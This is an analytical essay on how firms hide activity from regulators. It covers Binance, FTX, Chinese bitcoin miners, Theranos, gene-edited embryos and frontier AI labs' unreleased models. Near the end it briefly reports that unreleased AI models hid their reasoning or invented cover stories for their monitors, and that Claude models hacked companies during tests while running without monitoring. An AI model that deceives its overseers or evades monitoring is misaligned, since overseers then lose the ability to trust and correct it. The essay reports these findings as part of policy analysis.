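In an earlier speech, reprinted as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Discusses American Leadership in Digital Finance*, Atkins described how issuers responded. Some set up offshore foundations, and some refused to distribute tokens to Americans. Others handed control of a network to its users earlier than they wanted, because a token whose value does not depend on a managing team fails the last part of the Howey test. Atkins called some of this "decentralization theater", which suggests that the team often stayed in charge. Such handovers are a form of relabelling, although an issuer who really gives up control also changes the product. Atkins wanted looser rules and had once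 advised the industry, so he had reason to emphasize these drawbacks of regulation.

### Binance

Changpeng Zhao launched Binance in 2017 and built it into the world's largest crypto exchange without naming a headquarters. According to Institutional Investor's *Crypto’s Tax Shelter Problem*, when someone at a conference asked where the company was based, he replied that Bitcoin doesn't have an office either. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued Binance in 2023. The CFTC's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), which settled the case, found that Binance used a "maze of corporate entities" to obscure who owned and controlled the platform and where it was.

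Binance did nothing to keep Americans out for its first two years. In June 2019 it announced that it would block them and open a separate American exchange, Binance.US. The court found that the block barely worked. Customers could still trade without identifying themselves if they withdrew less than two bitcoin a day. From September, people connecting from American internet addresses could get past a pop-up window by clicking a button to certify that they were not American. Binance also published a beginner's guide to virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and hinted that they could unlock restricted sites. Staff helped large American traders open new accounts with new identity documents. In January 2020, 19.9 per cent of customers were in the United States.

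Binance then hid these customers in its own records. One monthly report labelled 16 per cent of registered users as being from the United States, and the next changed that label to "UNKWN", for unknown, according to *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*.

Zhao wrote in a 2019 chat that Binance would not have grown as big if it had blocked Americans from the start, and that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". According to the charging document quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *CEO of world's largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023), Binance decided not to comply because complying would make it harder to attract and keep American users.

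In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. It had made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users, according to FX News Group's *Binance agrees to pay over $4B for US law violations*. If Binance would have earned none of that profit by complying, evasion was profitable on average as long as the chance of such a penalty was below about 37 per cent (1.6 divided by 4.3). This calculation leaves out the value of growing faster than law-abiding rivals, so the real break-even chance was probably higher. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

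Binance's managers were evading rules already in force. The company's guilty plea covered money-laundering controls, registration as a money transmitter and sanctions. It did not concern securities law, although Binance is often cited in the argument over how unclear that law is. The CFTC's case was about derivatives. Zhao called Binance's position a "grey zone", but Garland said that Zhao and other managers understood that these laws applied to them.

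In a separate lawsuit in June 2023, the SEC alleged that Binance.US was part of a scheme to evade securities law. It quoted Binance's compliance chief telling a colleague that they were running an unlicensed securities exchange in America. It also alleged that an adviser had proposed a "Tai Chi" company in the United States to draw regulators' attention and protect the main exchange from liability. According to The Block's *SEC claims Binance implemented much of a so-called 'Tai Chi' plan* (2023), Binance had called a 2020 press report of such a plan false and defamatory. The SEC dropped the lawsuit in May 2025, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The CFTC's findings come from a settlement rather than a trial, and Binance admitted the facts in its guilty plea but neither admitted nor denied most of the other findings.

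When the encryption company RSA opened its Brisbane subsidiary, it told the regulator and the press. Binance could not be so open, because it had moved its legal seat away from American rules but kept its American customers. Traders have to be able to find an exchange, so Binance could not hide its existence and instead hid who its traders were. Its foreign seat gave it little legal protection, because a CFTC regulation forbids activities abroad designed to evade American derivatives law, and the settlement found that Binance had broken that regulation.

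### FTX

The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, misused billions of dollars of customers' money. Crypto executives soon argued that unclear American rules were partly to blame, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the American exchange Coinbase, blamed the SEC. Duke University's *The Crypto Industry Wants America to Become the Bahamas* (2026), a sceptical commentary, summarises the argument that FTX settled in the Bahamas because the United States had no proper framework for crypto, and would otherwise have operated at home under supervision.

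Bankman-Fried had encouraged this view before the collapse, when he told a Senate committee that clearer regulation was the most important step towards attracting crypto innovators to the United States, according to Cryptonewz's *Regulatory Clarity Would Bring More Crypto Trading to US*. He was lobbying for a bill at the time and a jury later convicted him of fraud, so his testimony is weak evidence.

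FTX's movements don't fit this pattern very well. According to Institutional Investor, it started in Hong Kong in 2019 and moved to the Bahamas in 2021, while its holding company was in Antigua. The article presents such places mainly as tax shelters. Bankman-Fried also ran a separate exchange, FTX US, for American customers. In testimony prepared for Congress in December 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Written Testimony Notes* (Bankman-Fried, 2022), he stressed that the international exchange accepted no Americans and was not based in the United States. American rules may have influenced where he put the larger business, but they did not keep him from opening a smaller one in the United States.

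A court-appointed examiner described FTX management's "efforts to obfuscate from government regulators and investors" how close the exchange was to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, according to ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management*. Alameda was spending customers' deposits, which FTX would have had to hide from regulators in any country, however clear the rules on tokens were.

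### Where crypto developers live

Neither exchange shows that uncertainty over securities law drove American work abroad. Advocates of new legislation rely more on surveys of where programmers live by Electric Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in crypto. The firm identifies developers from publicly available code and uses the locations they give in their online profiles.

The American share of crypto developers fell from 40 per cent in 2018 to 26 per cent at the end of 2023, according to Electric Capital's *The US Continues to Lose Its Share of Crypto Developers*. Electric Capital's *Asia Leads in Crypto Developers While the U.S. Continues to Lose Ground* (2024) put the share at 19 per cent in October 2024, about half its 2015 level, and warned that the United States could lose its edge without clear crypto policy.

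The American share of developers fell from 26 to 19 per cent in ten months. That is too steep a drop for emigration alone, and some of it probably comes from changes in the data. Only 110,000 of the 366,000 developers in the 2024 count had given a location. Electric Capital's earlier *Blockchain Developer Geography Analysis March 2023* (2023) had not mapped cities in certain languages and noted that it might therefore undercount China, India, Brazil and Indonesia. Filling such gaps would lower the American share even if no developers had moved.

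Even an accurate figure for the American share of developers is weak evidence of departures. If the share halves while the worldwide total triples, the number of American developers rises by half. Fortune's *The American crypto industry hangs in the balance* (2023), which called for new legislation, acknowledged that part of the decline reflected a more global industry.

Other rich countries provide a rough comparison. Germany, Australia, Britain and Canada were also among the countries that lost the most share, although the SEC does not regulate their domestic markets. India, Nigeria, France and Argentina gained the most. The timing also fits the regulatory explanation poorly. Fortune describes a loss of about two percentage points a year for five years, which began well before the SEC's most aggressive period under Biden. The agency had brought some crypto cases earlier, so fear of it may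 have contributed, but the survey shows no sign that the loss sped up when the threat grew.

The survey may also miss the response that issuers chose, which was to move their legal seat offshore. Such a move requires lawyers and a registered address, but the staff can stay in the country, and a programmer in California who works for an offshore foundation still counts as American.

### The change of policy in 2025 and 2026

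If fear of the SEC had kept firms away, some should have returned once the threat receded. The policy did change. In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins (tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar). That month Atkins promised to "reshore the crypto businesses that fled our country". In November he said he did not consider three kinds of token to be securities: those that run a decentralised network, collectibles, and practical tools such as tickets. Digital versions of shares and bonds would remain securities. In August 2026 the SEC proposed rules that would let crypto projects raise money from ordinary American investors, according to Law360's *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Leaves States, Platforms Guessing*.

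There is less evidence of firms returning. Atkins said that firms were lining up to ask about issuing digital versions of securities, but this doesn't show that they were relocating. Nexo, a European crypto lender that had blamed regulators when it announced its withdrawal from the American market in 2022, said in April 2025 that it would come back. This is what one would expect if regulation had caused the withdrawal, though Nexo was returning to American customers and had never been an American company. In July 2026, a year into the friendlier policy, the investment firm Digital Currency Group still maintained that the United States was losing ground, according to International Business Times' *A Major Crypto Firm Is Backing The Clarity Act* (2026). The firm was urging the Senate to pass a bill at the time, which gave it a strong reason to sound worried.

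That bill, the Clarity Act, would have divided oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC by statute. It failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026. American crypto rules therefore still depend largely on who controls the White House, and Atkins himself had warned that a future commission could reverse his approach. A firm deciding whether to return must consider what the SEC might do after the 2028 election. If few firms return, that would be weak evidence that the old rules did not matter, because firms may be staying away over rules they expect in the future.

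### Bitcoin mining and the Chinese ban

Bitcoin miners, rather than a central bank, keep the currency's accounts. Their computers around the world compete to add each new block of transactions to a shared record, and the winner receives new bitcoin. To win, a computer has to find a number that, when combined with the block, produces a result below a set target. No known method beats trial and error, so a miner's profit depends on how many guesses its chips make per second and how much it pays for electricity. The number of guesses per second is the hashrate, measured here in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

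China was the largest mining country until its government banned mining in June 2021. The worldwide hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June, less than a third of its level before the ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Analysts estimate the hashrate from how quickly the network finds new blocks, and miners cannot distort it by hiding where they are, so the fall shows that a large part of the world's mining machines stopped.

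Many miners then restarted elsewhere, and by late December total hashrate had almost returned to its earlier level. The hashrate recorded in the United States rose from 26 EH/s in June to 43 in August and 71 the following January. Rauchs reports in *Geographic shift* that Kazakhstan's share of the total rose from 8.2 per cent in April to 18.1 per cent in August.

*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) found that China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling sharply before the ban. Chinese regulators had grown more hostile during the first half of 2021, so some miners may have left early. But American mining also grew by two-thirds in those months, which would have reduced China's share even if no Chinese miner had moved.

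Expected rules may also have influenced where miners went. Russia had plenty of energy and a border with China, yet its recorded hashrate fell by a third between August and January. The Cambridge researchers suggest that miners saw a political risk there because the Russian central bank was campaigning to outlaw mining. Kazakhstan welcomed many miners, then ran short of electricity, raised taxes on mining and began a crackdown on unregistered miners.

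### How much mining stayed in China

The Cambridge figures show no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 30 EH/s in September, or 22.3 per cent of the world total. In January 2022 China's share was still 21.1 per cent.

Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the rewards. A pool can see the internet address each miner connects from. The Cambridge researchers could not locate machines directly, so they used totals by location from several pools. A miner who connects through a VPN or other relay (a proxy) in another country is recorded at the relay's location. Ireland had 4.7 per cent of recorded world mining in August 2021, according to Blockworks' *China’s Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%*, although the researchers knew of no significant mining there.

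The researchers acknowledge that nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining capacity in a month. They think it more likely that many Chinese miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign relays just after the ban and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. Miners have a financial reason to prefer a nearby relay, because a slow connection can cost them a reward.

The published percentages support this. They imply that the worldwide hashrate grew by about 16 EH/s from August to September while China's recorded total grew by 30 EH/s, so the combined total recorded for other countries must have fallen. The American share fell from 35.4 per cent to the 27.7 per cent reported in South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, which means the recorded American hashrate fell by about 5 EH/s during a boom in American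 mining. The simplest explanation is that the August data counted some Chinese machines as American, although miners switching between pools could have had a similar effect.

The zero was therefore almost certainly wrong. The 22 per cent could be too low, because some Chinese miners were probably still using foreign relays in September. It could also be too high, because three of the four pools that supplied data had Chinese roots, so the sample may have contained too many Chinese miners. In October 2025, more than four years after the ban, the mining data service Hashrate Index estimated China's share at about 14 per cent. The worldwide network had grown several times larger since January 2022, so even that smaller share meant more mining in China than there had been then.

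In the hiding model, almost every factor favors hiding for a miner. The network pays whoever finds a block, wherever they are, so a hidden miner keeps all of the benefit B, whereas an exchange would lose it without customers. Secrecy requires little more than a relay and a discreet source of power. According to the Cambridge researchers, underground miners used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites, which kept the chance of detection low. The ban threatened the whole business, so C was high. Moving abroad was the better choice for a large operator who could afford to ship machines and whose electricity use was hard to disguise.

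### How far mining resembles AI training

Like cryptocurrency mining, training a large AI model takes specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and a developer can do it far from the eventual users. Supporters and critics of an AI pause could both cite the Chinese ban, which shut down most of the country's mining within weeks but left a substantial underground industry.

However, mining is much easier to divide among sites than AI training. Each machine guesses on its own and exchanges only tiny amounts of data with its pool, so a hundred machines in ten sheds earn about as much as a hundred in one hall. In AI training, thousands of chips work on the same model and must constantly share their results. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle, so developers have trained frontier models in large clusters, whose power demand is difficult to hide.

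This difference may shrink. Researchers have trained smaller models across distant sites with methods that exchange data much less often. Developers also spend a growing share of computing power on having a model attempt many tasks and learn from the results, and separate sites can run those attempts with little communication. Even with such methods, a secret laboratory would still be harder to run than a secret mine. A miner with one machine earns a small income immediately, while a developer with a thousandth of the necessary chips has no frontier model. Before having anything to use or sell, the secret developer has to assemble far more hardware, keep it running for months and employ skilled staff who say nothing.

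## Start-ups in stealth and the editing of human embryos

Many start-ups keep skilled staff quiet for months even when they face no ban. A company in stealth does not announce its product, and its website, if it has one, is usually vague. Employees and job applicants sign nondisclosure agreements. Most such companies announce themselves within a year or two, often when they have raised money or have something to sell, but nobody can count those that close without ever announcing themselves.

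Start-ups usually work in stealth for commercial reasons. A young company does not want a larger rival to copy its idea before it has a product, or customers to judge it on a prototype that barely works. It may also be preparing patents, and it can stay quiet a little longer after filing because patent offices normally publish applications only after 18 months. A short period of stealth is therefore not a sign that a company fears regulation. Secrecy that continues after a company has started selling to the public is harder to explain by these commercial reasons.

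### Theranos

John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of medical research, criticised this kind of secrecy in *Stealth Research*, a short 2015 essay in the medical journal JAMA. He complained that some companies presented medical inventions through press releases and news articles instead of peer-reviewed papers, so other scientists could not check them. His main example was Theranos, a Californian company that promised to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Investors valued it at about $9 billion and it was already testing patients, but Ioannidis found its technology described in the business press and hardly at all in medical journals.

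Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and kept it in stealth for about ten years. She said secrecy protected the company from the large testing firms it hoped to displace. In October 2015 John Carreyrou reported in the Wall Street Journal that Theranos ran only a small fraction of its tests on its own machine and used other manufacturers' equipment for the rest. The company later voided two years of results from the machine. It closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

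Theranos could sell most of its tests without prior approval because of a gap in American regulation. A company normally has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a blood-testing device is accurate before selling it to laboratories. For decades, however, the FDA chose not to enforce this for "laboratory-developed tests", which a single laboratory designs and uses itself, such as tests that hospitals made for their own patients. Theranos could use this exemption because it kept its machines in its own laboratories and sent patients' samples there. Another agency oversaw the laboratories, but it did not review the evidence for a new test before patients relied on it.

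In 2014 the FDA announced a plan to end the exemption. Theranos publicly supported the plan and voluntarily sent some of its tests to the FDA. The agency cleared one of them, for herpes, in July 2015. But Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018) describes how, in 2013, managers kept a state inspector away from the room that held the company's own devices.

Theranos was secretive mainly because its machine did not work well enough, and a published study would have revealed that to investors and regulators. Fear of a new rule explains little of the secrecy. The exemption mattered because it let Theranos reach patients without going through an approval process, which would have forced it to show its data to somebody. In 2016 the FDA shelved its plan to end the exemption. It issued a rule in 2024, but a federal court struck it down in March 2025, so the exemption remains.

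### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first children born from gene-edited embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Chinese health regulations had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003, so he was concealing work that was already prohibited.

Provincial investigators found that He Jiankui started the project in June 2016 and later used a fake ethics certificate to recruit eight couples in which the man had HIV, according to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019). China does not allow people with HIV to have assisted reproduction, so he arranged for others to take the men's blood tests. According to South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified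 baby case*, the court found that he had also deceived the doctors, who did not know that the embryos they implanted had been edited. Two women became pregnant, and one had twins.

He planned to reveal the experiment eventually. He had confided in several American scientists, hired a publicist and recorded videos about the twins. When MIT Technology Review found his entry in a clinical trial register and broke the story, he released the videos within hours. The investigators concluded that he wanted "personal fame and gain", and fame required publicity. He needed secrecy only until the authorities could no longer prevent the births. Philip Zimmermann had similarly made his encryption program impossible to recall, though he did so while it still seemed legal.

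Investigators held He Jiankui solely responsible, which suited the authorities, and said he had raised the money himself. But in 2019 the health news site STAT reported on documents that listed China's science ministry and his university among the funders. The court heard the case behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot tell how much any official knew.

The 2003 regulations carried no criminal penalty of their own, so prosecutors charged He with illegal medical practice. The court gave him a three-year prison term and a fine of 3 million yuan, or about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). He and two colleagues pleaded guilty, and the colleagues received shorter sentences. The science ministry had already promised better laws and ethics review, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene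 edited babies research* (2019). Since March 2021 China's criminal law has specifically prohibited implanting an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

In the hiding model, the new law raises the penalty F but does less to raise the probability of detection. That probability was high in this case because He Jiankui wanted publicity. A doctor who edited embryos for paying parents and did not want fame would be much harder to catch.

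### Companies that want to edit embryos

American law restricts embryo editing indirectly. *Sen. Cornyn Letter to HHS on Embryonic Gene Editing* (Cornyn, 2025) points out that federal money may not pay for research that modifies human embryos, and that the FDA may not review applications for trials that involve modified embryos. Because a trial needs the FDA's permission, nobody can lawfully begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States. Privately funded laboratory work on embryos is still legal in most states. Congress has to renew the restriction on the FDA each year in the budget law.

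Companies in this field therefore have to guess whether the rules will become looser or stricter. Lucas Harrington, the founder of the San Francisco company Preventive, believes they could change in the industry's favour, according to an MIT Technology Review article reposted by Cybertechmag (2025). In 2025, however, three scientific and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global ban, according to *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against embryo editing.

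Preventive was the most secretive of these companies. It incorporated around May 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*. That August, Harrington said in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025) that his investment firm was "evaluating whether it makes sense" to help build a company in the field. His statement may have been accurate, since founders sometimes register a company before they commit to it, but it gave listeners no indication that Preventive already existed.

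Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) called Preventive's work a "secretive project" in the Journal's investigation, *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, and reported that executives had privately spoken of a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Harrington said this was inaccurate. Preventive had been looking for places that allow embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned in the US*. The company announced itself only after the reporters began asking people close to it about its work. It then disclosed $30 million in investment and promised not to run human trials unless research showed the method to be safe. Its investors include Brian Armstrong of Coinbase and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

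Five weeks after the article, Senator John Cornyn asked the health secretary to confirm that Preventive was following federal rules and to work with the Justice Department on checking other companies. Preventive has since described its methods in a job advertisement, *Scientist (Gene Editing)*, but has remained reluctant to talk to reporters. It declined KQED's invitation, and WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reported that in spring 2026 it did not answer a question about whether it was still operating. In May, Piquard's *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (2026) still counted it among the companies pursuing the idea.

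About five months of silence is normal for a new biotechnology company, so it can't all be attributed to regulation. The search for a country that allows embryo editing is much better evidence of regulation's influence, since a company with laboratories and investors in California would have little other reason to consider the Emirates. Harrington also had to consider public hostility. A journalist excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society described scientists who privately favour embryo editing but are too timid to say so.

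Preventive's two American rivals were more open. Bootstrap Bio's chief executive announced the company's formation on LinkedIn in 2024, and it planned to run tests in Honduras. Manhattan Genomics, of New York, launched publicly in August 2025 and named its scientific advisers in October. Both had stopped work by the end of 2025. Bootstrap ran out of money, and the founders of Manhattan Genomics, Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli, fell out.

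Hysolli told WIRED that the dispute was over a Cayman Islands company of the same name, which Tie controlled separately and which undermined their "open and transparent mission". Tie says Hysolli knew about it from the outset. Investors often use Cayman companies for tax and legal convenience, and nothing published so far shows that this one was a way around the American ban. No regulator closed either start-up. Fear of the law may have discouraged Bootstrap's investors, but the company's chief executive did not say so.

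None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy abroad. In 2016, however, John Zhang, an American doctor who ran a fertility clinic in New York, announced the birth of a boy through a related technique, three-person IVF, which replaces faulty mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) with a donor's. The same budget restriction blocks the technique in the United States, and Zhang had transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico, where he said there were "no rules". The FDA warned him in 2017 to stop marketing the technique. STAT found that by late 2026, clinics in countries without such rules were routinely offering it to foreign patients. Zhang's case is clearer evidence of offshoring than anything in pathogen research. The patient has to travel only once and pays for the treatment herself.

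Openness remains normal in universities. In 2026 Dieter Egli and colleagues posted a study of a gentler editing method before peer review. They reported that it caused less damage to chromosomes but still made unintended changes, according to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Academic scientists build careers on publications, and Egli's team was not trying to produce a child.

In March 2026 Tie founded another company, Origin Genomics, which promised in its launch statement to work only in the United States, under independent ethical oversight, and to limit itself to research. It also plans to offer three-person IVF if proposed laws allow it, and has hired an adviser who helped change state rules on experimental treatments. Tie hopes to get around the federal restrictions by using state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, according to the Center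 for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. It is doubtful that those laws could override a federal restriction, but Tie is trying to change or reinterpret the rules in public.

### Growing in public

The law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry described this strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017). A regulatory entrepreneur runs a business whose success depends on changing the law. Such a company often launches where the law is unclear, or even illegally, and grows as fast as it can. By the time officials act, it has so many customers that banning it would be unpopular. Pollman and Barry call this growing "too big to ban".

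In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, backed a limit on the growth of Uber's ride-hailing fleet. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed long waits or no cars, and invited customers to write to the city. The mayor dropped the plan within days. That November the home-rental site Airbnb spent more than $8 million to defeat a proposal in San Francisco to restrict short stays. It organised its hosts and guests to campaign against the measure, and 55 per cent of voters rejected it.

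These victories did not always last. New York limited the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018, and in 2023 it began enforcing a registration law that removed most short-term rentals from Airbnb. But by then both companies were large enough to survive.

A well-known company can also hide from inspectors. In 2017 the New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers. The app showed them cars that did not exist, or none at all. Uber needed customers to see the service but did not want officials to collect evidence against it, much as Binance advertised its exchange while disguising its American traders.

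### When it pays to be seen

In the hiding model, p is the chance that a rule will bind a developer who works in the open, and a regulatory entrepreneur tries to lower it. With the figures used earlier and no penalty for hiding, a developer should hide if p is above 50 per cent. If loyal customers can lower p from 60 to 40 per cent, the developer does better by working in the open.

This works only once there are enough customers. A company is most vulnerable when officials have noticed it but few people would miss it, so it has good reason to stay hidden until it can grow quickly. Uber could win thousands of users in a new city within months. An embryo-editing company has no users and would need years of research before the first birth. An AI company may have many millions of users for its chatbot but none outside the company for an unreleased model.

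Public sympathy can partly make up for a group's small numbers, and parents who fear passing on a fatal disease receive a lot of it. This may be one reason Preventive says it is interested only in preventing disease, although the Journal reported that Armstrong has privately talked about improving traits such as bone density. But Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, told KQED that most couples with this fear can already have a healthy child by testing several embryos and choosing an unaffected one. The group that needs editing is therefore small, and opponents can point to a safer alternative.

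The need for capital usually pushes a company to disclose its work, though less so if a few rich people can supply the money. Preventive raised its $30 million before it had announced anything. Bootstrap told the public more and still could not find enough investors, which suggests that publicity does little to help when most investors dislike the project.

The severity of the expected rule matters because a company that operates openly has to survive long enough to change it. Uber could pay its drivers' fines and keep operating while it lobbied. He Jiankui could not have done the same, because officials who learned of his plan could have stopped it before the first pregnancy. A company facing a total ban has the most to gain from changing the law, but the least chance to build up customers who would help.

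## Frontier AI companies and their unreleased models

Unlike an embryo-editing start-up, the leading AI companies already have millions of customers, and officials don't need to search for these companies. Their newest models are much harder to see. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI use models that nobody outside the companies can, sometimes for months, and some of those models may never be released to the public.

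### How far ahead the internal models are

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by policy researchers Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya, described this practice. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 but was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. Delaney and Acharya approved of testing models in-house before release, but they expected the gap between internal and public models to widen because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if competitors cannot use it.

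In November 2026, METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, provided a way to measure the gap between Anthropic's public and internal models. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at the company. They saw performance data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the two groups of models, dating each model from when most employees could use it.

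The chart uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to put models that took different tests on one scale. The method, item response theory, comes from the marking of school examinations. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark (a standard test for AI) has a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

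score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The ratings are the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so a model can be rated even if many of its scores are missing. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them the company's own, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanatory page. Ratings from Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with the public ones.

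In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart to calculate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. Other ways of counting give 4.5 to 5.4 points.

The index has no natural unit, so the gap is easier to judge as a length of time. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's scores, puts the company's progress at 15.5 points a year for earlier models and 28.8 for more recent ones. Gaining 5 points takes just under four months at the earlier rate and about two months at the more recent one.

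The gap in points can therefore also grow even if a company's behaviour has not changed. A three-month wait before release produces a gap of about 4 points at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. Patel makes the same argument about the future. To find out whether companies are holding models back for longer, one has to measure the delay in months.

By that measure there is little sign of a change. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023, when no American law on such models was close to passing. The comparison is rough, because employees may not get a model on the day its training ends. The 5-point gap is also uncertain. On the public index, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the gap. Anthropic's ratings are presumably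 more precise, because it uses more tests.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and said many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some of these models have hidden their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Staff have discussed keeping future models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones.

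These accounts are anonymous, and people who talk to reporters about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues. But neither company denied the substance of the accounts. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so was costly.

### Why a company might hold a model back

Patel worries that releasing models that threaten jobs could provoke the government. This is part of a broader argument that the drawbacks of releasing a model are growing and the benefits are shrinking. A public model needs training in skills that are useless for AI research, such as designing slides. Patel also argues that a company can expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of what it has now.

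In the hiding model, this means that B, the benefit of disclosure, falls and p, the chance that disclosure brings a rule, rises. If B drops from 20 to 5 in the earlier example, hiding becomes the better choice once p is above 35 per cent instead of 50. The value of using the AI model in-house does not affect the choice as long as the company can use it there whether or not it discloses.

B is probably not falling yet. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and notes that revenue pays for more computing power. A company that stopped releasing its best models would have to persuade investors to replace that money. Patel's prediction also depends on a public reaction that has mostly not happened yet. He thinks AI that can do some office jobs from start to finish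 is still a year or two away, so fear of that reaction is unlikely to explain a gap that Delaney and Acharya already described in 2025.

However, the US government has already reacted to a release. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access by all foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. The order came three days after launch (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*) and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had reviewed showed only minor, already known software flaws. The government lifted the order around 1 July, still without giving an explanation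 (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

This is the best support for Patel's view that releasing a model can provoke a government. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, but this openness did not protect the company. A rival could reasonably conclude from this that p is higher than it had thought.

But the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers, so a government alarmed about a model can restrict its use inside the company too. The order also didn't stop Anthropic from releasing models, and the company launched improved versions of both in November. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the order, so other companies may have attributed some of the trouble to its poor relations with Washington.

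The order also directly increased the measured gap. Brinton's figure rises from about 5 points to 5.4 when it accounts for the weeks when Fable was unavailable. During those weeks, regulation kept the public from using a model that its developer wanted to sell.

Safety is the motive employees and companies give most often. Patel objects that a model too dangerous to release must also be too dangerous to use for building its successor, since a company that cannot stop customers from misusing a model can hardly be sure of controlling it in its own data centre. Recent practice gives this objection some support. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that companies had often left safeguards off for internal models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic acknowledged that when Claude models hacked three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring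 it uses on public versions.

The two risks are different, however, because a company can choose and monitor its employees but cannot vet millions of customers, a few of whom may want help with a weapon. A sincere fear of misuse could therefore lead a company to withhold a model from the public and still use it carelessly in-house. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. It announced this publicly and published a long account of what the model could do.

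Computing cost is probably another important reason that companies keep models unreleased. Chips that serve customers are not available for research, and a very large model may cost more to run than customers will pay. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers a few months after launch, because a cheaper model did much the same work. AI is also stronger inside the companies partly because they can use more computing on one problem, and releasing a model would not give the public that computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure of 10,000 times as much as ordinary users have.

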